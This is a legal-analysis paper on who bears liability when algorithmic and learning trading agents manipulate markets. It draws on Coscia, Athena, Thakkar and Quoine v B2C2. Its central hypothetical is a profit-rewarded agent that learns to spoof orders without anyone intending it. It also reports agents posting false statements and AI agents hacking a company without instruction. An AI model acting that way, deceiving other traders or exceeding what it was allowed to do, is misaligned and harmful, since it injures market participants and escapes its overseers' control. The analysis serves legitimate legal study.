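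The clearest recent example is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Phillips* (2025). Neil Phillips ran a hedge fund that had paid about $2 million for an option on the South African rand. The option would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 rand at any moment before early January 2018. A week before the deadline, in the middle of the night after Christmas, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to sell dollars. He sold $725 million in less than an hour. When the rate reached 12.499, he told the banker to stop and asked for proof of the price.

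All these trades were real, and they left Phillips's fund with about 9 billion rand that it did not want. Phillips had written to the banker that his "aim" was to "trade thru" 12.50, and six days earlier he had discussed with an employee pushing the rate down. At trial, a defence expert suggested that he might have bought the rand to keep the fund exposed to a further rise in the currency after the option paid out, which would have been legitimate. The jury convicted him of commodities fraud. The Second Circuit upheld the verdict and held that the jury did not need to find an artificial price.

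Lawyers still disagree about exactly what intent a jury must find in such a case. Longyear, Siffert and Shemtob (2024), in *A Closer Look At Novel Jury Instruction In Forex Rigging Case*, questioned whether the trial judge had defined it correctly. The Supreme Court did not settle the question when it refused to hear Phillips's appeal in June 2026, because a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on it. The petition by Hecker Fink (2026), Phillips's law firm, asked which trades and which foreign deals the statute covers, not how to define intent. Lambert (2026), in *US Supreme Court Denies Latest Phillips Appeal*, therefore reads too much into the refusal by interpreting it as full support for the conviction.

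Prosecutors can lose even when a trader's purpose is clear. Avraham Eisenberg bought a crypto token on several exchanges to raise its price, borrowed against the inflated value of his position on a platform called Mango Markets, and took over $100 million. He publicly called this a "highly profitable trading strategy". According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the judge agreed that he had manipulated the price, but threw out the manipulation conviction because the government had not shown that the crime took place in New York. The judge also acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the platform had no rule against manipulation and did not require borrowers to repay, so he had not lied to it.

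### Athena Capital: a legal strategy with one addition

In October 2014, the SEC announced its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm, Athena Capital Research (SEC, 2014). The firm traded around Nasdaq's closing auction, which matches the remaining buy and sell orders at a single price at the end of the day. Ten minutes before the close, Nasdaq begins to publish the imbalance between buyers and sellers in each stock. If there were too many sellers, Athena would place an order to buy the surplus in the auction. It would also sell the same stock in ordinary trading before the close, aiming to buy it back at a lower price in the auction. *Athena price manipulation fine highlights risks of HFT* notes that this basic strategy was legal.

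The manipulation came in the last two seconds. Suppose, using invented figures, that Athena sells 8,000 shares gradually at $20.00, then another 2,000 in a burst at an average of $19.95, driving the price down to $19.90. If it buys back all 10,000 shares in the auction at $19.90, it makes $900. If it had sold all 10,000 gradually at $20.00 and the auction price had been $19.98, it would have made $200. The burst could therefore be worthwhile even though the last shares sold for less.

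Athena's program for these trades was called Gravy. Other algorithms, called Collars, gave its auction orders priority over competing orders, so that they were at least partly filled more than 98 percent of the time. Between June and December 2009, Athena accounted for over 70 percent of Nasdaq trading in the affected stocks in the seconds before the close. Those figures show Athena's dominance but not why it wanted it. In *Mulheren*, the court thought it proved little that the defendant had also done about 70 percent of the trading in the stock that morning.

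Carberry, Little and Pell report in *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* (2014) that the SEC cited many internal emails to show that Athena knew about its effect on closing prices and intended it. In some of them, staff called this "owning the game".

The SEC did not have to prove that Athena meant to manipulate prices when it first designed the auction strategy. According to the SEC, the firm refined its algorithms over time and focused increasingly on dominating the close. The intent therefore appears in the decisions to add Gravy and to keep using it once staff understood its effect. A firm that starts with an innocent design can still acquire a guilty state of mind after releasing a system, by seeing what it does and choosing to keep it running.

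The case is weak as precedent, though. Athena paid $1 million and neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning. The settlement also came roughly five years after the trades. In a similar case about a learning model, the firm might no longer have the parameters the model used when it made the trades.

### Coscia: the programmer's testimony

*USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), written by Judge Ripple for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Chicago, is the main appeal decision on spoofing by algorithm. Michael Coscia traded futures with two programs he had commissioned from the programmer Jeremiah Park. In one sequence, the software offered to sell five copper contracts slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at rising prices, which made demand look strong, and the five contracts sold. Next it bid for five contracts one price step lower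 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts above that bid. The price fell, the small order filled, and the program cancelled the large ones. The sequence took about two-thirds of a second. The software repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times over ten weeks in 2011 and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

Coscia argued that his large orders were real, since anyone could have traded against them, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders anyway. Cancellation alone therefore could not prove the case. The court relied on six pieces of evidence, and four of them came from trading records:

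- On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 percent of his small orders filled but only 0.08 percent of his large ones, a ratio of about 445 to 1.
- He was responsible for 96 percent of all cancellations in Brent oil futures on another exchange during the two months he used the software.
- Only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent for other high-frequency traders.
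- His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade. For other traders, the ratio ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

Coscia's pattern of orders may be the most revealing evidence of his intent. A compliance director at the second exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia used two sizes, with very different cancellation rates.

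The other two pieces of evidence came from Park, who testified that Coscia wanted the program to act "like a decoy" and wanted to use the large orders to "pump" the market. Park also said he designed the software to avoid filling the large orders. It cancelled them after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or when a large order began to fill, or when the small order had filled completely. Under those rules, a large order could almost never trade except by accident. The jury convicted Coscia, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction.

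The twelve-day market maker would probably produce trading records much like Coscia's, but no programmer could testify as Park did, since nobody asked for a decoy or wrote the cancellation rules. Coscia testified that years of watching the screen had taught him that more trading happened when one side of the market was larger than the other. Cartea and colleagues' learning agent exploited the same regularity. But Coscia also told Park what to build, and those instructions gave the prosecution its best evidence.

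The spoofing statute requires that a trader intend to cancel an order when placing it. Coscia's software placed more than 450,000 large orders, too many for him to have decided on each one. In effect, the court treated the purpose he had given the program as his purpose every time it placed an order. This works for a fixed algorithm because its instructions remain the ones he commissioned. If the program had learned to spoof after he switched it on, prosecutors could not have relied on his original instructions. They would have had to prove that he later discovered the spoofing and let it continue, which raises the problem of determining what a firm knows about a strategy that nobody chose.

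Ripple also explained why ordinary conditional orders are legal. A stop-loss order sells a security if it falls to a certain price, and the trader wants it to execute if that happens. Coscia, by contrast, always intended to cancel his large orders. This distinction could be less clear with a learned strategy. Cartea and colleagues' market maker, for example, sometimes gained when its large order filled. A person who knowingly used such an agent could argue that its orders were conditional, even though they misled other traders in much the same way as Coscia's.

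Cosme, who favours criminal liability for individual traders, argues that high-frequency trading does not have the problem found in many corporate cases, where nobody can trace the wrong to one person. That was true of Coscia, who was easy to identify because he ordered a program to his own specification. It is much less true when one person writes an update rule, another sets the reward, and the harmful strategy emerges months later.

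### Thakkar: the person who wrote the code

Prosecutors have also tried to hold a developer responsible. Jitesh Thakkar's company built custom trading software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing a major US stock-index future. One function changed Sarao's order slightly whenever other orders arrived at the same price, which moved his order to the back of the queue and made it less likely to fill. In 2018 the Justice Department charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting Sarao's spoofing. According to Mark, he was the first person to face criminal spoofing charges without having traded.

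Thakkar tried to have the case dismissed by quoting a line from *Coscia* that limits prosecution to "the pool of traders" with criminal intent. The judge refused because *Coscia* did not address non-traders, so the line was not binding, and because the ordinary law on aiding a crime applies to programmers too.

At the trial in April 2019, the government had the software and called Sarao as a witness. But the function showed only that Thakkar had helped a customer avoid having his orders filled. The conspiracy charge required proof that Thakkar and Sarao had agreed to spoof, and the judge acquitted Thakkar of it during the trial for lack of evidence. The jury still had to decide whether he had aided and abetted spoofing by knowingly helping Sarao do it. It split ten to two for acquittal, and the government dropped the case.

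The judge declined the prosecutors' request to instruct the jury on willful blindness, which may have made a large difference. This doctrine treats people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. With that instruction, the jury could have convicted Thakkar without proof that he actually knew about the spoofing. Mark thinks the government could win a similar case with stronger facts, and neither the mistrial nor the decision to drop the case set a precedent against that. Thakkar's company later settled a civil case with the CFTC.

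For a developer, the important moment is when they learn what the customer intends, which may be while writing the code or when the customer asks for a change. Thakkar built the function that Sarao wanted, but the developer of a general learning agent may build nothing specific to spoofing, and there may be no spoofing plan when the agent is delivered. If the customer later reports strange cancellations and the developer keeps supplying updates, a prosecutor would have a stronger case.

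### The European approach

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation differently. Under Article 12(1)(a), a transaction, order or other behaviour is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, "false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or if it secures, or is likely to secure, a price "at an abnormal or artificial level". Neither test mentions intent. Article 12(2)(c) applies this definition to orders and cancellations by "algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies", including those that make genuine orders harder to identify or that start or strengthen a trend.

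A regulator could therefore treat the twelve-day market maker's orders as manipulation without finding that anyone wanted them. The firm would have a defence only if it could show that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. National regulators have accepted very few practices, mainly contracts under which a broker supports trading in a particular company's shares. Placing and cancelling misleading orders would not qualify.

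For false information, the test is what the person knew or "ought to have known". That test would apply to a false social media post like those in Byrd's experiment. A firm that let an agent post without checks would struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect false statements. The SEC would have to prove scienter for the same post under Rule 10b-5. It could rely on negligence under section 17(a)(2), but only if the firm obtained money or property through the post in an offer or sale of securities.

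The UK had an effects-based test before the Regulation. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the regulator did not have to show that Winterflood Securities, a market maker, had meant to mislead anyone. The UK kept the text of Article 12 when it left the EU.

EU law differs from US law here, but intent still matters in several ways. A real order is not obviously a "false" signal, so regulators often use evidence of the trader's plans to show that it was. The European Commission's list of manipulative practices describes spoofing as using orders "with no intention to be executed". National law can also require fault before anyone is fined. In Germany, for example, the regulator must show intent or a serious form of carelessness. Individuals at a firm are responsible only if they took part in the decision to carry out the activity, which is hard to apply to a strategy that nobody decided on.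 Regulators must also consider the degree of responsibility when they set a penalty.

Criminal liability is narrower still. A separate directive from 2014 requires most EU countries to make manipulation a crime, at least when it is serious and intentional. Countries may go further, but the directive does not require them to criminalize an unintended strategy.

US brokers already face a rule that resembles the European one. In 2016 FINRA banned its members from engaging in or facilitating a "frequent pattern" of spoofing or layering, and Mark notes that FINRA can prove a violation without evidence of improper intent. The rule defines the conduct as a sequence: orders on one side of the market, a change in supply or demand, a trade on the other side, and then cancellation of the original orders. FINRA never said how often the sequence must occur to be frequent. The eleven isolated attempts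 before the market maker's flip might not count, but its behaviour afterwards almost certainly would. But the rule applies only to FINRA's members and does not cover futures, where the spoofing ban still requires proof that someone intended to cancel.

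## When nobody chose the strategy

The main US fraud and spoofing laws require a guilty state of mind, which gives the firm in the twelve-day example a defence. Its agent began to spoof on day 12 without anyone wanting it to or noticing. A defence lawyer could make the argument in four steps:

1. Manipulation requires scienter.
2. Only persons have scienter.
3. No person intended the learned strategy or knew of it.
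4. So no one is liable for manipulation.

### Why the argument is hard to dismiss

Bathaee (2018) considers a similar case in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*. A designer builds a system of neural networks to trade shares, with profit as its only goal and access to prices, news feeds and a Twitter account. The system makes money. The designer can see that it cancels many orders and reposts news articles before and after it trades, but can't tell why. Then a share price crashes, and investors sue over the cancelled orders and false statements in the reposts. The designer replies that the reposts were a complete surprise.

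Unlike Coscia's program, this one contains no instruction to mislead anyone, and the designer can point to tens of thousands of ordinary trades for every dozen or so withdrawn orders. The designer could have prohibited the tactic, and Bathaee regards the failure to do so as probably negligence, which is not enough for most criminal laws or fraud claims. Bathaee concludes that there will almost never be any liability if the test is whether the creator intended the effect.

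European scholars Azzutti, Stiehl, and Wolf-Georg Ringe similarly argue that "intent" and "causation" can fail as legal tests when an opaque system trades autonomously. Azzutti and Stiehl summarize the three scholars' article in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021).

In the series *Agentic AI and securities law*, Hall (2026), a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, calls the problem a "vanishing defendant". Securities law "depends on pinpointing who decided what, and why", but an agent can act for long periods without human direction at each step. In the article on manipulation, Hall adds that the doctrine has always assumed an actor who means to mislead the market. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, written after OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction, Hall asks what could replace scienter if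 no person is behind a financial crime. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the law on hacking may be no clearer.

These writers see the gap as a reason to change the law. The gap is narrower than the four steps suggest, because only some manipulation offences require scienter. The EU's administrative ban and FINRA's rule on spoofing patterns do not require it, and section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act may not either. Rule 10b-5 and the futures spoofing ban do, so the outcome under them depends on what people knew and when.

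### A warning changes what people know

Even if nobody knew of the strategy on day 12, someone may know by day 20. Criminal law generally requires the guilty state of mind and the act to coincide, but the state of mind need not exist when the act begins. In the English case *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, possibly by accident, and then refused to move it. The court upheld his conviction for assault because he had formed the intent while the car was still on the foot. A trading agent is an easier case because it keeps placing new orders. If a manager learns of the spoofing and lets it continue, the manager's state of mind coincides with every later order.

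The rule also protects the firm, because knowledge gained on day 20 can't make the orders from day 12 spoofing. At most, it may help show what the manager suspected earlier.

Recklessness can count as scienter for part of the period before anyone knows for certain that the agent has changed, but courts that accept it set a high bar. In Law360, lawyers writing for defendants describe the standard as recklessness so extreme that it approaches intentional misconduct. They advise companies accused of misleading investors about AI to show that their leaders relied on documented internal assessments. A firm whose agent drifts could try the same defence with its approval report. The defence would work well for the first eleven days but badly after a surveillance alert, because the report describes an agent that quotes prices and the manager would then have evidence that it does something else.

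The Second Circuit takes a somewhat broader view of recklessness. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), which concerned a clothing retailer's statements about its inventory, it said that recklessness can include failing to check information that a defendant had a duty to monitor. A regulator could use this against a manager who never opened the daily cancellation report. But *Novak* was about misleading statements, and recklessness won't be enough if a court treats the agent's orders as open-market manipulation and requires intent to manipulate.

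Thakkar's prosecutors wanted the jury to consider willful blindness. In the leading case on that doctrine, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court said this goes further than recklessness, but found that Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, met the test. Pentalpha had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy.

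The decision concerned patents, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggested that the same standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Willful blindness requires deliberate action. A manager at the market maker who leaves an alert unread may be careless or reckless. A manager who suspects spoofing and tells the analyst to stop saving the order data has acted deliberately to avoid knowing, much as Pentalpha did when it withheld information from its lawyer. Even then, willful blindness replaces only proof of knowledge. If an offence requires a purpose, such as inducing others to trade, prosecutors must still prove that purpose.

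A firm is not normally willfully blind under the *Global-Tech* test just because it chose a model that nobody can understand, since the people choosing the model don't yet believe that it will probably manipulate the market. This applies to all three sources of opacity that Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl describe in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*: a firm may want to keep its methods secret, its staff may lack the expertise to understand the system, or the method itself may be too complex. The answer might be different if the people choosing the model had seen an earlier version spoof in a simulation and then picked a less transparent one.

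General warnings have a smaller effect. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will come to see cyber incidents carried out by AI agents as foreseeable. Such warnings help to prove negligence, as do the published experiments in which learning agents discovered spoofing. They are weaker evidence of recklessness, and are no evidence that a particular manager knew what a particular agent was doing.

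### What the firm knew

A company has no mind, so US law usually attributes its employees' state of mind to it. The company is responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, and federal courts apply this rule to crimes as well as civil wrongs. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the looming problem of criminal scienter* points out that a company's criminal liability still depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Arguing that only persons have scienter therefore does little to protect a company once one responsible manager has it.

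It gives more protection when several employees each know only some of the facts. Suppose a surveillance analyst learns that one account cancels nearly all its large orders, but assumes that an ordinary quoting program is reacting to a volatile market. The developer knows that the agent is still learning, that it experiments with cancelled orders, and that it is rewarded only for profit, but never sees the surveillance alerts. Neither knows that the agent has learned to mislead other traders, though a person with both sets of facts would probably suspect it.

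In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. A customer had repeatedly used several cheques at once to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash, and the bank had not reported these withdrawals as the law required. Many courts have since refused to combine employees' knowledge to establish fraud. In 2010, for example, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected collective knowledge as a basis for scienter in a case about false claims for government money.

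The same question arose in a recent securities trial, in which investors claimed that Exxon had misled them about the value of oil and gas assets in its annual report for 2015. According to Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026), the Texas judge told the jury that the company could have the required state of mind, or scienter, only if it was "possessed by a single corporate official" who had made or approved the statement or supplied information for it. The jury found for Exxon and three former officers on every claim. Juries don't give reasons, so the instruction may not have decided the case. If a court applied the instruction to trading, the relevant official would presumably be whoever ordered or approved the agent's activity. The analyst and the developer would each know too little, and the firm would lack scienter until someone put their information together.

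Some courts don't require investors to name that person at the start of a case. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), the Seventh Circuit imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Someone senior enough to know the truth must have approved the announcement. A regulator could try similar reasoning with the market maker, whose earnings per opportunity rose from 1.0 to 1.4 after the flip. Somebody on the desk probably noticed the extra profit. But profits also rise for innocent reasons, so that person could have noticed the increase without knowing about the spoofing.

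The single-official rule can favor a firm that keeps its surveillance staff and developers apart, because such a firm is less likely to have any one employee who understands what the agent is doing. Willful blindness would apply to a firm whose managers separated them to prevent that understanding. If the separation is only bad organization, regulators have to rely on supervision rules.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, challenges the claim that only persons have scienter. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) starts from the philosophical theory that a mind can include external aids, such as a notebook that a person with memory loss relies on. Diamantis argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems.

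Diamantis's approach would be easy to apply to the twelve-day agent. The agent selects the cancellation as part of its behaviour, so if its selection counts as the firm's intent, the firm intended to cancel. The approach is harder to apply to Cartea and colleagues' market maker, because it chooses one action at a time and sometimes benefits when its large order fills. A court would have to decide whether a high estimated value for a sequence of actions amounts to a plan. Courts do not appear to have adopted Diamantis's approach in manipulation cases.

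The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, reach a similar position from existing doctrine. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they point out that courts have never observed intent directly, but infer it from conduct and attribute it even to corporations, which have no minds. This is a good reply to the claim that machine autonomy makes intent meaningless. However, when a court attributes intent to a corporation, it normally starts with an employee who had it. If no employee knew about the strategy, the court would have to attribute intent to the corporation without such an employee.

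### *Quoine v. B2C2* and the programmer's knowledge

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a contract case, but it deals directly with whose knowledge counts when software acts alone. B2C2 used a market-making program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Quimbee's *B2C2 Ltd. v. Quoine Pte. Ltd* says that B2C2's owner, Maxime Boonen, wrote the code in June 2016 and included "deep prices" to protect the company in uncertain market conditions. These prices were favourable enough to B2C2 to make trading worth the risk.

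In April 2017, a fault stopped Quoine's system from using prices from other exchanges. Quoine's order book emptied, and the system began closing customers' positions at whatever price was available. B2C2's program sold those customers ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the normal rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were not binding because the customers had made a fundamental mistake and B2C2 knew it, or should have known. But two computer programs had made the contracts, and no human at B2C2 knew about them at the time. Four of the five judges asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only a mistaken person would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of the mistake. They decided that he had not foreseen such trades, so Quoine lost.

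The judges also had to decide when the programmer's state of mind mattered. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the trial judge had considered Boonen's state of mind only when he wrote the software. The Court of Appeal extended the period up to the moment when the program made the contract. This made no difference to Boonen, but it could be decisive for a system whose behavior drifts after release. If a firm's programmer learned on day 15 that its agent was misleading people, a court following the trial judge would ignore that knowledge, while one following the Court of Appeal would consider it for every later trade.

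Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have set the trades aside. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, because he considered it unhelpful to ask what a programmer had in mind months earlier. He concluded that such a trader would have recognized at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen sent an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which Asia Law Network takes as a sign that he had no sinister intent. The email also fits Mance's view, since it suggests that a person who looked at the account would quickly suspect an error.

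The majority's approach works because B2C2's program was deterministic. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) defines this as always producing the same output from the same input, without being able to develop its own responses. Boonen could therefore know in principle what his program would offer in any situation, including ones he never imagined. The market maker's developer knows how the agent updates its estimates, but the resulting behaviour depends on rewards the agent hasn't yet received. If a court asks only what the developer knew about the orders, it will always find that the developer knew nothing about those on day 12.

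It is also unclear when the programming of a learning system ends. If each update counts as programming, the agent was reprogrammed on day 12, but no person did it. If only the developer's work counts, the developer may have changed jobs long before the harmful trades. A court might instead look at whoever was operating the system, or adopt Mance's question about a reasonable observer. That question would suit learning systems better because it doesn't depend on who programmed them. But it is closer to a test of negligence than of knowledge, and a US court could not use it where a statute requires scienter.

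### From approval to the decision to continue

Adding people to the twelve-day example makes the timing clearer. A developer employed by the firm builds the agent, and a desk manager approves it on day 0. The agent starts to spoof on day 12. On day 15, the surveillance software alerts an analyst, who reports the alert to the manager. On day 20, the manager decides to keep the agent running.

| Day | Person | What the evidence could show | Records that would help to prove it |
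|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer and manager | Usually negligence at most, but recklessness if a test had already produced spoofing | Reward formula, test results, approval file |
| 12 | Nobody | No knowledge, but perhaps negligence if nobody had checked the earlier cancellations | Saved parameters, order log, record of who opened the log |
| 15 | Analyst | Notice of a suspicious pattern, or knowledge if the analyst identifies the cause | Text of the alert, time of opening, notes, message to the manager |
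| 20 | Manager | Knowledge or recklessness, and possibly intent | Briefing, chat messages, profit reports, written decision |

On day 0, the developer's test results matter most. If they show only quoting, an accusation of recklessness would have to rest on the design, which combined live learning, a reward based only on profit, and no limit on cancellations. A court might well consider that design careless without finding an extreme departure from ordinary care. But if a simulation had shown the agent spoofing after a few weeks, and the developer released it without telling anyone, the developer would have known about the danger, though not when it would occur.

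For day 12, the saved parameters could help the defence. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, warns that authorities could find it extremely difficult to tell whether a person trained a system to manipulate or the system learned to do so on its own. In this example they could tell, because the estimate for cancelled orders starts at 0 and rises by a small amount each day, which is strong evidence that nobody planted the strategy in the finished agent. A large neural network has no such readable number, but its saved versions would still show that it quoted at first and spoofed later. The firm has neither kind of evidence if its system overwrites the parameters every night.

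The effect of the alert depends on its contents. Honest market makers cancel most of their orders, so an alert about a high cancellation rate is weak evidence of spoofing. But if the alert shows that small orders on one side fill while large orders on the other side almost never do, the analyst has good reason to suspect spoofing. The same pattern helped to convict Coscia. Under a rule like the one in the Exxon trial, the analyst's knowledge might not count as the firm's, since the analyst neither ordered nor approved the trading. The firm is at much greater risk once the manager has that knowledge too.

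The manager also needs to explain the five days before the decision. The manager may have had the developer examine the agent during that time, which suggests good faith. But if the manager read the message on day 15 and did nothing, even though switching off the agent would have taken a minute, a regulator could argue that the recklessness began then. Message records normally show when someone opened a warning, but not whether they understood it, so the manager's reply is often better evidence.

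The decision to keep the agent running on day 20 can reflect different states of mind. Suppose the manager writes, "We reviewed forty of these episodes with the developer, they look like inventory control, check again on Friday." If the review was genuine, this is at worst negligent. Suppose instead the manager writes, "It's making 40 percent more, leave it alone until someone complains." This manager knows about the behaviour and wants to keep the profit, which comes from misleading other traders. Prosecutors would argue that a person who knows the agent will cancel the large orders, and keeps it running for that reason, intends the cancellations. The defence would reply that the manager only tolerated them. *Coscia* doesn't settle this, because Coscia wanted the decoy orders from the start.

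A failed repair is an intermediate case. Suppose the manager has the developer deduct 0.2 from the reward whenever the agent cancels a large order. The reward for spoofing falls from 1.4 to 1.2, which is still more than the 1.0 for quoting, so the agent continues to spoof. The attempted repair is evidence that the manager didn't want the spoofing. It also proves that the manager knew about the problem, so failing to check whether the repair worked would be hard to excuse.

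These records are useful only if an investigator can connect them. The order log needs to identify the parameter version behind each order, and the alert needs to identify the agent as well as the account. The firm should also stop any automatic deletion once it expects a legal dispute, because US courts can penalize a party that loses electronic evidence after that point. The alert on day 15 may trigger this duty to preserve evidence.

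### Which update caused the orders

Even if a person had the necessary state of mind, someone must still connect that person's conduct to the orders, and private investors must also connect the orders to their losses. Azzutti thinks machine learning can make causation practically impossible to prove, because the systems are opaque and interact with so many other traders. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, is less pessimistic about human responsibility and rejects the idea that the machine acts independently of the people involved. Kim thinks the main difficulty is how many people's conduct contributes to the harm.

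In the twelve-day example, the twelfth update tipped the balance, but it is no more to blame than the other eleven. Each of the first twelve trials earned the same reward, and if the agent had skipped any one of them, it would have flipped on day 13 instead. Under the usual legal test, conduct causes an event if the event would not have happened but for that conduct. A spoof order on the afternoon of day 12 would not have happened without all twelve updates. An order on day 20 would have happened even if any one of them had been skipped, so no single update caused it under this test.

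The test gives clearer results for human choices. At half the learning rate, the system would not have spoofed on day 20 but would have on day 30. With a large enough penalty for cancelled orders, it would never have spoofed. So the missing penalty is a cause of every spoof order, while the learning rate is a cause of only the early ones.

That doesn't make the developer liable. Negligence claims also generally require that a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, and Bathaee argues that this requirement can't be met when even the creator can't predict how a system will behave. That argument is too sweeping for an agent that can place and cancel orders, because a developer can foresee the kind of misconduct without knowing the detailed strategy or the day it will begin. Bathaee's point is stronger for a system that finds a form of manipulation nobody has described before.

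With a real model, an expert would need to investigate these questions by running saved versions. The simplest experiment is to give each version the same recorded market situation and see what it does. If the version from day 11 quotes and the version from day 13 places a large order that it then cancels, the change happened between them. This works with an opaque neural network, since the expert only needs to observe its decisions. If the firm saved 1,000 versions and the behaviour changed only once, the expert can find the change in about ten tests by testing the middle version, discarding half of the range, and repeating. Bathaee emphasizes the need for a saved version in a different kind of case, where an investor must prove that its own model relied on a false statement.

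It's harder to show what would have happened with a different reward. The expert has to train the agent again in a simulated market, and the result depends on how easily large orders mislead the simulated traders. The result also varies by chance, so one run proves little. Suppose the agent learns to spoof in 950 of 1,000 runs with the original reward and in 10 of 1,000 with a cancellation penalty. That would be good evidence that the missing penalty made the difference. The other side's expert could weaken it by producing a plausible market in which the agent learns to spoof in 300 runs with the original reward and 250 with the penalty.

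The manager's decision on day 20 raises fewer of these problems. If the manager had switched the agent off, it would have placed no more orders, and investors would not need a simulation to prove that. They would still have to show how much the later spoofing cost them, but they could trace the loss to one person's choice on a known date.

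## Reasonable care and supervision after release

If nobody at the firm learns about the spoofing, or the manager switches the agent off as soon as the alert arrives, prosecutors may have no one to charge with manipulation. Regulators can still bring a case if the firm was careless, because several US rules require financial firms to look after their systems with reasonable care. A firm can break these rules without anyone intending harm or knowing about it. The rules differ for investment advisers, who manage money or give advice for a fee, and brokers, who carry out trades.

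### What an adviser owes its clients

US law treats an investment adviser as a fiduciary that must act in its clients' best interest. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (2026) restates the two parts of this duty for advisers who vote their clients' shares. The duty of care requires the adviser to reasonably understand the client's objectives and make decisions in the client's best interest. The duty of loyalty requires full and fair disclosure of all material facts about the relationship. A broader SEC interpretation from 2019 adds that an adviser with a continuing relationship must keep monitoring the client's investments. Testing a model only before release is therefore not enough for such an adviser. The law firm Troutman's article *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* treats understanding,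 testing and monitoring AI tools as part of the duty of care.

The SEC enforces these duties mainly through section 206 of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Section 206(1) bans schemes to defraud clients and requires scienter. Section 206(2) bans any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client, and lower courts have read it to require only negligence. The distinction goes back to *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), in which an adviser bought shares, recommended them in its newsletter, and sold them when the price rose, without telling its subscribers. The Supreme Court held that the SEC could get a court order requiring disclosure without proving that the adviser meant to hurt its clients or that any of them had lost money.

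The SEC often finds in its orders that a firm "willfully" violated section 206(2). In these orders, "willfully" means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. Under that definition, a firm that deliberately publishes a description of its model, and carelessly gets it wrong, has acted willfully.

Rule 206(4)-7, known as the compliance rule, requires registered advisers to adopt and implement written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, and to review them every year. When it adopted the rule in 2003, the SEC said that a lack of adequate policies is a violation even if the firm breaks no other rule. An adviser that released a self-updating model with no procedure for checking what the model had learned could therefore be in breach from the day of release.

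The duty to supervise is narrower. Under section 203(e)(6) of the Act, the SEC can penalize an adviser that failed to reasonably supervise "another person" who then broke the securities laws. The adviser has a defence if it had suitable procedures, followed them, and had no reason to think they weren't working. A trading agent is not a person in this sense, so the provision covers drift in the agent's behaviour only when an employee also broke the law.

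### Two Sigma: a known weakness and the employee who used it

Two Sigma, an investment adviser in New York, trades for its clients using computer models that forecast how securities will perform. It kept the models' machine-learning parameters in a database that many employees could write to, so any of them could alter how a live model behaved without changing its code. Employees had recognized the weakness by March 2019, but Two Sigma didn't fix it until August 2023.

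On paper, the firm had an approval route for small changes to live models and a ticket system for handling changes. But the ticket system did not require anyone to review the change itself, and an employee could bypass both procedures by writing directly to the database.

Between November 2021 and August 2023, one Two Sigma employee made dozens of unauthorized changes to fourteen live models. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) identifies the employee as Jian Wu, who had created or helped create the models. It alleges that Wu told the firm the models were producing original forecasts, when the changes made them copy forecasts from the firm's other models, and that Wu earned millions of dollars in performance pay as a result.

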